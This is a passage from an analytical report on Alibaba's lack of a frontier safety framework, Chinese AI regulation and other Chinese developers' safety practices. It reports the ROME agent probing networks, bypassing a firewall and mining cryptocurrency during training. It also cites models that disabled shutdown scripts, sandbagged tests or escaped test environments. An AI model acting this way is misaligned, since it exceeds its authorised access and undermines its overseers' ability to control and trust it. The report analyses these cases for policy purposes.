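Alibaba would also have had to decide which safeguards would still work after people downloaded the model. Filtering the training data largely would, but Alibaba did not announce that measure until three months later, for the closed Qwen4-Max. The model card for Qwen3.8-Max mentions no such filtering, and The Batch listed the model's training data and methods as undisclosed.

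Finally, someone would have needed the authority to stop the release. The card does not name anyone who approved it or describe a result that would have prevented it.

Alibaba chose to make the open version more limited than the hosted one. The open version handles only text, while the hosted one also accepts images and video. Without special settings, the open version can take in about 262,000 tokens (fragments of words) at a time, compared with one million for the hosted version. Companies must credit Qwen if their products have more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, and some businesses that sell access to the model need a separate licence once they earn more than $50 million a year. These are the only numerical thresholds reported for the release, and they seem to have a commercial purpose.

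A framework might have led to the same outcome. Alibaba could have tested the model, found it no more dangerous than Kimi K3, and released it with that explanation. Outsiders could then have argued about the tests and about whether Kimi K3 was a fair baseline.

Alibaba will soon face the same decisions again. It plans to open-source a set of smaller models based on the technology in Qwen4-Max (Deutscher, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*). It has not said what tests those models must pass before release.

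### The ROME agent

The follower argument is about misuse by customers. It doesn't apply to what a model does during training, because a stronger model elsewhere doesn't protect the developer's own servers.

ROME is an agent for programming and similar tasks, built on a Qwen3 model. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by its developers, describes how ROME took actions during reinforcement learning that nobody had asked for. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers, including attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

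The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team compared the firewall's records with its own logs and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code. In the most striking case, the agent had connected to an outside computer in a way that can let someone bypass a firewall. It had also diverted processors from training to mining, and none of its tasks called for either action.

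The team interpreted these actions as "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools on its own. Their account shows that ROME issued the commands, but not why, and it includes no logs that outsiders could use to test other explanations, such as the agent copying harmful code it had come across.

In response, the team went through its logs and sorted the problems into three groups: safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness. It then built practice tasks containing hidden hazards. One is a routine code-editing task that could lead the agent to change protected system files. The team also prepared examples of agents completing such tasks safely, to use in further training, and called on other researchers to study the problem. This is probably the incident that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers considered "properly addressed".

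The response was substantial, and the team was unusually open about an embarrassing failure. But they learned of the problem from an ordinary firewall, after the agent had acted outside the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. In their account, they do not say how many incidents there were or mention pausing training.

ROME was also far from the frontier. It completed about a quarter of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, so it would probably not have reached OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity. Even if Alibaba had copied OpenAI's 2025 framework, it might not have had to take any extra precautions. To cover such a case, Alibaba would need rules that apply to weaker agents too, such as how to contain them during training and when developers must stop a run after an incident. The developers later released ROME openly and used it in their own coding tool. In their account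 of the episode, they do not mention a safety test that it had to pass first.

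## Do Chinese rules require a framework or take its place?

No Chinese rule known to be in force obliges Alibaba to publish a frontier safety framework. State regulation might still explain why it has none. Alibaba answers to regulators before it offers a model to the Chinese public. They can question the company in private and refuse to let a service launch, so a voluntary public document serves no obvious purpose. When Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their first frameworks in 2023, no American agency had to approve a new model, and outsiders had little else to rely on.

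Alibaba has not cited state supervision as its reason for publishing no framework, so this explanation is an inference, but outsiders can partly check it. If state supervision takes the place of a framework, the authorities should be testing models for the same dangers and should have some idea of which results would stop a release. The table lists the main rules and tests that might meet these conditions.

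| Rule or test | When it applies | Does it bind Alibaba? |
|---|---|---|
| Filing regime | Before a company offers generative AI to the public in China | Yes |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Throughout development and use, as guidance | No, but regulators can measure companies against it |
| CAICT's safety tests | In the 2026 round, when a company registers its models | No |
| Industry ministry's safety benchmark | Under construction since July 2026 | No |
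| Revised Cybersecurity Law | In force since January 2026 | It adds no binding duties for AI developers |
| Export controls on AI hacking tools | Draft of October 2026 | Not unless the government adopts them |

### What the filing regime tests

The filing regime dates from August 2023, when interim measures on generative AI took effect. Before a company offers the Chinese public a service that could sway public opinion, it must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The consultancy Trivium China analysed 3,739 generative AI tools in the registry, according to a 2025 issue of ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding.

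The assessment mainly covers content and data. Testers check samples of the training data for illegal material, then judge the model's answers against 31 risks. The risks fall into five groups: political and violent content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. In one test, at least 90% of the answers to 1,000 or more questions must be acceptable. In another, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. A model can pass both tests and still have dangerous knowledge, because a refusal does not show what the model could have done.

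The Chinese rules also have gaps that matter for Qwen. The 2023 measures exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so they would not cover an agent like ROME while it is still in training. They do not apply to someone who downloads a Qwen model and runs it abroad, either.

### Framework 3.0

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, released the third edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. It wrote the document with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to a notice on the state news agency's website (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). The previous edition, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) analyzed, lists Alibaba in its acknowledgments, so the company is probably familiar with the framework's ideas.

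Framework 3.0 is guidance. In a television interview reprinted in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that it is not mandatory law but that regulators can use it as a yardstick for companies. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* likewise describes the earlier editions as a governance toolbox, not hard law. Alibaba could ignore Framework 3.0 without breaking the law, although an official could still hold the omission against it.

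#### Loss of control and deceptive models

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers several of the dangers found in Western frameworks. Its preface says that AI has begun to improve itself and urges vigilance about whether the technology will advance beyond what humans can foresee and control. One of its five governing principles, on preventing loss of control, calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control.

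TC260 also lists ways in which a model may depart from what its developer intended. The model may acquire permissions or outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive the people evaluating it, or hide its real abilities. The committee cites industry reports of such cases:

- Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
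- Some deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, once they detected that they were in a test.
- Some broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

ROME's unrequested cryptocurrency mining and its connection to an outside computer would fit the same description, but TC260 does not name the models it means.

Deception is a problem for any rule that depends on test results. Suppose a developer promises to restrict any model that completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks. A model that can complete 70% of them but deliberately completes only 30% would escape the restrictions, and the developer would believe its rule had worked. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations.

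The committee criticises both closed and open-weight models. The developer of a closed model designs its safeguards alone, under rules that outsiders can hardly audit. Users of an open-weight model may remove or weaken its safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy. The criticism of open-weight models applies directly to most of the Qwen family.

#### How TC260 grades risk

The nearest equivalent of a capability threshold in TC260's principles is risk grading, which also has its own appendix. The principle is to grade risk by the AI's application setting, level of intelligence and scale of use, then match countermeasures to the grade.

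"Level of intelligence" is the part that most resembles a capability threshold. But the principle itself does not describe an ability that would move a model into a higher grade, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. General intelligence is also a poor substitute, because two models with the same overall ability can differ greatly in what they know about biology.

The other two criteria suit a finished product better than a general-purpose model. A hospital that installs a diagnostic system knows the setting and roughly how many patients it will use the system for. When Alibaba publishes a model's weights, it doesn't know how many people will use the model or in what settings. An extortionist running a single copy would rank low on scale and might never disclose the setting. A capability threshold avoids this problem because the developer can apply it before releasing the model.

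Even a precise grade would not bind Alibaba, because the document is not binding. But regulators and customers could ask about the grade, and Alibaba could make an if-then commitment by announcing what it will do at each grade.

#### The guidance for developers

Framework 3.0 includes about two pages of guidance for developers of models and algorithms, followed by guidance for those who deploy, operate and use AI. TC260 adopted this arrangement in version 2.0, when it rewrote its advice to follow the AI life cycle, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Companies are to build safety into design, development, launch, operation and retirement, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster 央广网.

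Alibaba's governance page follows the stages of a model's life, much as TC260's guidance does, so Alibaba may believe it already publishes what the Chinese government expects. That would explain the page's structure, but the guidance doesn't prevent a company from adding thresholds.

Under the plan an official researcher described to the broadcaster, companies assess their own compliance, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. This could be stricter than most Western frameworks, which often lack independent audits. But in the same report Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre under the internet regulator, conceded that compliance testing still needs work. He said regular professional testing was urgently needed for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. His examples did not include dangerous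 capabilities.

### Tests by state-linked institutes

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated think tank, has published safety tests of AI models since April 2024. It works with the China AI Industry Alliance, whose voluntary safety pledge Alibaba signed. The first round included questions about a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", so the tests have covered more than illegal content.

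In July 2025 CAICT released an evaluation of 15 models that write code: nine Qwen models, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI, drawing on a later CAICT study, reported that one model was rated "controllable risk", three low risk, nine medium and two high.

CAICT anonymised most of the results, so readers cannot tell how each Qwen model did. But at least five of the nine Qwen models must have been medium or high risk, because 11 of the 15 models were and only six of the 15 came from other developers. The totals don't show whether either of the two high-risk models was a Qwen model.

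These ratings seem to depend largely on how readily a model complies with a harmful request, and they do not measure dangerous capability in the sense used by OpenAI. *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, describes evaluations of coding models by a state-affiliated think tank, apparently CAICT, which found that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. On a test of this kind, a weak model that obeys every request can score worse than a strong one that usually refuses, although the strong one may be more dangerous once somebody removes its safeguards.

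The tests can still reveal serious problems. CAICT reported that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content three times as often when testers used prompts designed to induce it. CAICT again did not name the model, so customers could not avoid it and rivals could not check the finding.

The high-risk ratings had no known public consequences. For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. The round was to cover coding models, AI smartphones and how autonomously AI can write software, among other things. A good certificate helps a company sell its product, so companies have a reason to take part, but also a reason to stay away if their model is likely to do badly.

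CAICT also lacks the power to stop a release. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this as a general problem in China and the United States, where the bodies that know most about testing models often have no regulatory authority, while those with authority lack the specialised capacity to evaluate frontier models. In the preface to its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), CAICT wrote that safety evaluation was becoming harder and that industry urgently needed a systematic framework for action.

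In July 2026 a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began recruiting companies and experts to build a second state-linked test, a safety benchmark, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The centre considered existing frameworks inadequate and wanted a standard platform to help companies comply with the rules.

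The benchmark will have six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will cover 31 risks in five categories, as the filing regime does, so the centre is probably building on the existing list. Automated stress tests and human reviewers will check for false answers, data leaks and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Unless the centre adds to this plan, Alibaba could get an excellent score without anyone learning whether Qwen can carry out a cyberattack or help someone make a weapon.

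### Legislation and the draft export controls

China's government planned a comprehensive AI law but shelved it in 2025. Legislators have instead added AI provisions to existing laws. The most prominent example, the revised Cybersecurity Law, created no binding duties for AI developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

Work on legislation has since picked up. By October 2026 Chinese experts had drafted their own AI laws, according to a brief listed in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026). On 3 November the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, 凤凰网 reported. This announcement creates no duty for Alibaba, and a future law could focus on content and data, as the filing regime does.

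The standards may come sooner than a law. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that TC260's priorities for 2026 include agent safety, guardrails and the grading of AI applications. It also describes a standards group led by Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Lab. At the group's first meeting in March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". CAICT and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security each hold a vice-chair position, so the group includes some of the testers as well as people closer to enforcement.

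Alibaba may be waiting to see what the state will require before it commits publicly. That would be a reasonable business decision, but Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI reacted to approaching American and European deadlines by publishing more. The difference may be that those rules call for such documents, whereas nobody yet knows whether a Chinese law would.

China's most concrete proposal so far, made in October 2026, would ban exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software vulnerabilities. The draft cites the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The proposal was still open for public comment in late October.

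This proposal comes closer to a capability threshold than the filing regime does, because it would restrict a technology based on what it can do. But the categories fit specialised hacking tools more easily than general-purpose models. Qwen can write ordinary software and may also be able to find flaws in it. The reported terms don't specify how good at finding flaws a general model would have to be before the restrictions applied, or whether publishing its weights online would count as an export. Concordia AI's headline on the controls was "not the end of open weight".

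If the final rules did cover general models, Alibaba would have to measure how well each one finds vulnerabilities before publishing its weights. That would be a dangerous-capability evaluation with a legal consequence. It would not cover biological weapons or loss of control, and the results might go only to the government. An export rule also does not cover releases within China.

### Rules on paper and supervision in private

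SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, says a Chinese lab can meet every rule without testing for dangerous capabilities. The written rules support this view. The filing regime covers other matters, Framework 3.0 is voluntary, and CAICT's tests are optional and mostly anonymous. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI governance institute at China University of Political Science and Law, made a similar point in an interview summarised by ChinAI. She said Chinese rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses, and depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

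*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and asserts that Chinese companies do not run such tests before deploying new frontier models. This is harder to establish for Alibaba, because the unconfirmed finding of no significant uplift from Qwen4-Max, if genuine, would mean that the company ran such a test without any known rule requiring it.

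The opposing view is that officials supervise companies informally and learn more than outsiders can see. Zhang's mention of reporting to the government points to one possible channel. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* also reports that officials have held high-level, closed-door talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu since June 2026 about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The options ranged from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Nothing had been decided at the time of that account.

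A government that is considering such measures presumably wants to know what the models can do. It could also act without a published rule, since few large Chinese companies would ignore a request from the Ministry of Commerce, which led the talks. Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at Trivium China, describes a Chinese "willingness to slow model releases". But she connects this willingness to a long contest over whose technology developing countries will use and who will set the rules. A delay would therefore not necessarily mean that a model had failed a safety test.

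Qwen's releases do not settle the matter. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August, about two months after the talks began. Officials may have examined the model and found it acceptable, or they may not have examined it. In November Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed, perhaps because of official pressure or because it wanted to earn more from its best model.

Several observers describe a Chinese government that is still deciding how to govern AI. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers have been preparing for some of those risks. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda, but that officials had not decided what they thought about it. A Trivium China podcast describes the state as balancing the competitiveness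 of Chinese models against cybersecurity and control. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that the government may introduce different levels of oversight for open-weight models. These accounts make it less likely that the government has a settled but secret system of thresholds, since officials would hardly still be debating the basic approach if they had one.

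ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a possible future in which licensing covers a model's cyber capabilities as well as its political output. Regulators could create this stricter system by adding a test to the existing filing regime, although they would also have to extend the regime to published weights. The article presents this as a scenario, which fits the view that the present system does not work that way.

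On the available evidence, SemiAnalysis is right about the written rules. Informal supervision probably exists, but nobody has shown that it includes tests for severe harm. This assessment would change if there were a documented case of officials delaying a model because of a dangerous ability, or if Alibaba said that it gives the results of severe-harm tests to the government.

It is equally uncertain whether Alibaba merely defers to its regulators. The Future of Life Institute came close to saying so when it attributed the company's safety rating largely to Chinese regulation. Much of the evidence fits that view, including the lack of any safety commitment that Alibaba made on its own. But no rule is known to have required the company's researchers to publish the ROME incident. No final rule required Alibaba to filter hacking material from Qwen4-Max's training data either, but the company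 announced the filtering about a month after the draft export controls appeared, so it may have been anticipating what the state wanted.

Deferring to regulators has some merit, because a company can't rewrite a law as it can its own pledge. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. A regulator that can block a launch could protect the public better than a voluntary promise, but it can use that power well only if someone has measured what the model can do. According to Zhang, Chinese regulators rely on developers to behave responsibly and report problems. If Alibaba in turn relies on regulators to tell it which dangers to test for, neither will have decided how dangerous a Qwen model must be before Alibaba holds it back.

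## Have other Chinese developers or institutes written one?

In July 2025, Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, published a framework that sets out how dangerous a model must be before its developer should hold it back. They intended it as an example for developers to follow. No Chinese company appears to have published its own by early December 2026. Z.ai came closest in November, when it co-wrote a set of rules for releasing open weights, but it did not promise to follow them.

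### The Shanghai framework

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework has two kinds of threshold. A red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model is approaching one. The lines divide models into three zones:

- In the green zone, the developer can release the model and keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, the developer has to strengthen its safeguards and control how people use the model.
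- In the red zone, the developer suspends development, release or both until it has reduced the risk.

The yellow line comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which proposed it as a complement to Western documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The Chinese framework therefore builds openly on the Western ones.

The second edition appeared in July 2026. A companion document, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), says the second edition has red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. Most of these risks also appear in Western frameworks, although OpenAI has dropped persuasion from its own.

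*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) quotes one of the 2025 edition's biological red lines as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". To apply it, a developer first works out how its model could contribute to that outcome. It considers the deployment environment (where people use the model and under what controls), the threat source (such as a small group with some laboratory training), and the enabling capability (what the model would have to do for that group, such as finding the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure).

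The developer then tests for that capability. The framework's suggested tests include WMDP-Bio, which has multiple-choice questions on hazardous biological knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical tasks in biology research. If the model does well enough that it could plausibly help the group, the developer would treat it as a yellow-zone model, restrict access and investigate further. If the developer then found that the model did lower the barriers, it would suspend the release.

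This procedure has the structure of an if-then commitment, but it binds nobody until a developer adopts it. The red line is also a verbal description that somebody has to interpret, like OpenAI's "meaningful counterfactual assistance".

### How six Qwen models did

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also tested 18 models available by 10 July 2025 against the lab's lines. Six came from Alibaba: three sizes of Qwen2.5, two of Qwen3, and QwQ-32b, which specialises in step-by-step reasoning. The others came from DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

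The researchers measured each model's general ability, then ran experiments in seven risk areas. In one cyber experiment, a model had to analyse a vulnerability and produce a working attack by itself. To test self-replication, they checked whether an agent could copy its weights, code and software environment to another machine without supervision. They also looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide its abilities.

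| Area of risk | Result for the 18 models |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | None crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | None crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Most might be yellow |
| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned |

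No model crossed a red line, and all six Qwen models were in the green zone for cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research. The overall results are less informative about Qwen in the other areas, because "most" of 18 models could mean ten, and 12 of the models came from other developers. QwQ-32b and the two Qwen3 models can reason before answering, so they could be among the yellow cases for self-replication or deception.

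The biological and chemical result is the hardest to reconcile with open weights. The researchers could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone, and they wanted more detailed study before making further claims. A yellow-zone model needs controlled deployment, which was no longer possible for the six Qwen models because anyone could already download them.

The results are also old. In 2025 the larger Qwen3 model nearly matched OpenAI's o4-mini on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, with 90.8 against 91.8. But on GAIA, which tests how well a model works as an agent, it scored 26.1 against 61.2. A model needs a long series of actions with tools to attack a network or copy itself to another server, so Qwen3's weakness as an agent probably reduced some of the risks. By August 2026 Qwen3.8-Max was third on a test of professional work by agents. The 2025 evaluation included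 no model from the Max line.

Shanghai AI Lab had already noticed that newer models tended to get worse safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the evaluation in February 2026 and covered five areas. Concordia AI, which runs a separate platform for monitoring frontier risks, announced in August 2026 that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The green results from 2025 are therefore little reassurance about the Qwen models of late 2026.

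### The pledge that Alibaba signed

Alibaba has signed one Chinese document about testing models for risk, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of December 2024. The China AI Industry Alliance lists Alibaba (China) Co., Ltd. first among 17 signatories. The others include Zhipu, DeepSeek, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, but not Moonshot.

The companies promised to have red-teaming experts "rigorously test AI models prior to their release or update". For large models, they would prioritize testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Such tests could show whether a model gives a doctor reliable answers, but not whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

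The nearest thing to a capability threshold is a promise to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines". Each company chooses its own baselines, and the pledge does not require it to publish them. Compared with an if-then commitment, the text looks like this:

| Part of an if-then commitment | What the signatories promised |
|---|---|
| A test before release | Yes, by red-teaming experts |
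| A named severe harm to test for | No weapons or cyberattacks, though research should cover "uncontrollable elements" in agents |
| A level that triggers action | "Risk baselines", with no level given |
| A stated response | To outline measures for reducing risks, with none specified |
| A condition for holding a model back | None |
| Publication | Governance measures, and each model's abilities, limits and potential risks |

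If Alibaba tested a Qwen model and found that it could carry out a serious cyberattack, the company would have to tell the public about potential risks, but it could do so in general terms in a service agreement. It would also need some process for reducing those risks. It could then publish the weights without breaking any specific promise.

The omission of thresholds is striking because the drafters seem to have consulted the Seoul commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found similar and sometimes identical wording in the two texts. But the Seoul text is mainly about setting red lines and stating what a company will do if a model reaches them. The Chinese text calls for more on data security and infrastructure and specifically mentions safety measures for open-source projects.

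Singer suggests an economic reason. The Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies, and red lines could have looked too restrictive. This is his inference about the collective pledge, and it does not explain why a company that had signed it could not add its own thresholds.

He also reports that the organisers of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit. He does not name them, so it is unclear whether Alibaba turned down an invitation. By December 2024, though, Alibaba had signed a document that closely resembled the Seoul text, so someone at the company very likely knew what the Seoul commitments required.

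The signatures may still matter later. The alliance works under the industry ministry's guidance, and Singer points out that an earlier pledge it organised became a foundation for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Alibaba could reasonably expect the safety commitments to shape rules in a similar way.

An update in July 2025 came a little closer to addressing severe harm. According to Zhang and colleagues, signatories agreed to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in high-risk situations. Five companies that had not signed in 2024 joined. The new wording still lets each company decide how much risk is too much.

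### Z.ai

Z.ai, then called Zhipu, promised a framework at Seoul, but Alibaba did not. Two years later, neither had published one. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai an overall score of 0.88 out of 4.3 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87.

That month Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, told staff in a memo that frontier AI should remain open to everyone. He argued that safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight rather than technological barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). A developer could use this argument to justify releasing everything at once, but it is also a reason to publish a framework, because outsiders can oversee a model much better if its developer publishes what it tested for and which results would have worried it.

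#### The delayed release of GLM-5.3

About a month later, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, citing the danger that people could use the model for harm as well as defence. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access. Tse and colleagues write that it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

A researcher at Concordia AI said this was, to their knowledge, the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights (ChinaTechNews, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). Concordia AI later wrote guidance with Z.ai, so it is not disinterested, but the sequence of events supports the researcher's description.

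Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks. Users of a downloaded copy can bypass all three measures. The delay gave defenders time with the model before attackers had it, so it did more for safety than these measures will now that the weights are public.

The delay was a decision about one model, GLM-5.3. Z.ai had not published a rule for which test results would lead it to keep a model's weights closed, so outsiders could not tell how close it had come to withholding these.

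#### Rules for releasing open weights

In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI published the document by Tse and colleagues, which adapts the Shanghai framework to open-weight models. Three of its eight listed contributors work at Z.ai. Much of the original framework assumes that a developer can check customers' identities, filter their requests and withdraw a model, none of which is possible for downloaded copies.

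The guidance therefore recommends lower thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones. The developer of an open-weight model cannot restrict it to careful users, and an unskilled user can download a version from which a professional team has already removed the safeguards.

For the same reason, a developer should test what a capable attacker could get from the model after further training, rather than rely on how the released version behaves. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training. Training on as few as ten unrelated examples has also undone attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge.

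The model's zone then determines how the developer releases it. If even a maliciously modified version would pose an acceptable risk, the model is green and the developer can publish the weights. If the model is yellow, the developer can give access to vetted researchers, or offer the model through its own servers while deciding whether to publish the weights. If the model crosses a red line, the developer suspends the release.

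Z.ai's co-authors accept part of the argument that developers behind the frontier need fewer precautions. They say a model well below the frontier needs only simple tests, one that matches the frontier needs standard evaluations, and one that exceeds the best closed models also needs an outside audit. But they warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases.

Alibaba could have applied these rules to Qwen3.8-Max. Its own figures put the model about level with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the guidance would have called for standard evaluations of dangerous capabilities before Alibaba released the weights. If the results had been yellow, Alibaba could have kept the weights closed and continued to sell access through its cloud service. It did offer the hosted version first, but no test result is known to have affected when it released the weights.

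The rules have weaknesses as a basis for a company's promise. Developers are supposed to reach an overall judgement by weighing the deployment environment, possible attackers, the model's capabilities and society's ability to withstand the harm. Considering society's defences makes sense, because a model that finds software flaws is less dangerous if hospitals and power companies can repair them quickly. But a developer that wants to release a model can always be optimistic about those defences, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong.

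The document also leaves out loss of control, because its contributors found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that risk worse. An incident like ROME's cryptocurrency mining, which happened during training, would fall under the main Shanghai framework instead.

The whole document is worded as advice, and Z.ai does not say it will classify its next GLM model this way or publish the result. If it committed to both, it would have most of a frontier safety framework and would finally have kept its Seoul promise.

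### Moonshot and the rest

Moonshot, the start-up behind the Kimi models, took a different approach from Z.ai by removing cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The model scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 90.5% without the removal, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

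The filtering had a measurable effect, but Moonshot still released a model that was much better at hacking than its predecessor. Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable protections for open weights, although a filtered model can still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool.

Moonshot also said that it aims not to extend the frontier of cyber capability with open weights. This aim is closer to a capability threshold than anything Alibaba has published for Qwen, including its announcement that it had filtered Qwen4-Max's training data, because it concerns what the model can do and implies that Moonshot would hold back or weaken a model that was too good at cyberattacks.

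It is incomplete as a commitment, however. "The frontier" could mean the best model anywhere or the best that people can already download. The second reading is much stricter, because the strongest closed models are well ahead of the downloadable ones. Either way, the limit rises whenever a competitor releases something better. Moonshot would also need to name a test and say what it will do if a model fails. The word "aims" also leaves the company room to make an exception.

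Moonshot did all this without having signed the 2024 pledge, so a signature is a poor guide to what a Chinese developer does. DeepSeek, which did sign, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattacks but has not published the results, as Zhang and colleagues note. Anyone looking only for a framework would have missed those tests, and Alibaba may have run similar ones. ByteDance has set up a new safety department, according to an October brief by Concordia AI, but this does not in itself commit the company to anything.

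Neither METR's December 2025 count nor the Future of Life Institute's index found a framework at a Chinese company, but the index graded only Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek. Another company, such as Tencent or ByteDance, could have published one after December 2025 and be missing from both. The evidence that no Chinese company has a framework is therefore good up to mid-2026 for the three graded companies and weaker for the rest.

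### What the comparison rules out

The Chinese government evidently does not prevent people from writing thresholds for severe harm. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, also leads a standards group under TC260, and he probably would not have been appointed if officials objected to his laboratory's red lines. Z.ai, a commercial developer under the same government, put its name to rules for suspending a release.

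Alibaba could adopt the Shanghai laboratory's framework now, and the laboratory has already tried the framework's tests on Qwen models. Releasing open weights does not rule out a framework, since Z.ai and Concordia AI have described how a developer can set limits before publishing the weights.

The comparison does not rule out a weaker explanation based on the Chinese setting, which is that Chinese companies may see little reason to bind themselves in public when their regulators do not ask them to. Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote its thresholds for others to adopt, and an institute loses little by recommending that a company delay a product. A developer that adopted such thresholds might have to delay its own products. None of the three Chinese companies in the index has published a framework, while all five American developers in it have.

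Mistral has no framework either, although it is French and promised one at the Seoul summit. Like the Chinese developers, it trails the American leaders and releases open weights, so a company's market position may matter as much as its government.

Explanations specific to Alibaba, such as its size or corporate culture, have also become less convincing as the main cause, because Z.ai and DeepSeek are very different companies and have not published a framework either. Such factors could still explain why Alibaba has done less than Z.ai, which publicly delayed a release on safety grounds, and Moonshot, which has described a limit on what it wants its open models to do. Alibaba has announced neither a delay nor a limit for the open-weight models it plans to build from Qwen4-Max.

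## Do Alibaba's leaders and Chinese AI experts take these risks seriously?

Frontier safety frameworks came out of a Western community that worries about AI causing a catastrophe. One explanation for Alibaba's missing framework is that this community has no counterpart inside the company. Alibaba has never said so, and people who offer the explanation can mean three different things:

- Chinese developers do not believe that AI could cause a catastrophe.
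- They believe it, but express their concern differently, for example through technical controls and cooperation with regulators.
- They see safety frameworks as a tool that American rivals use to slow China down.

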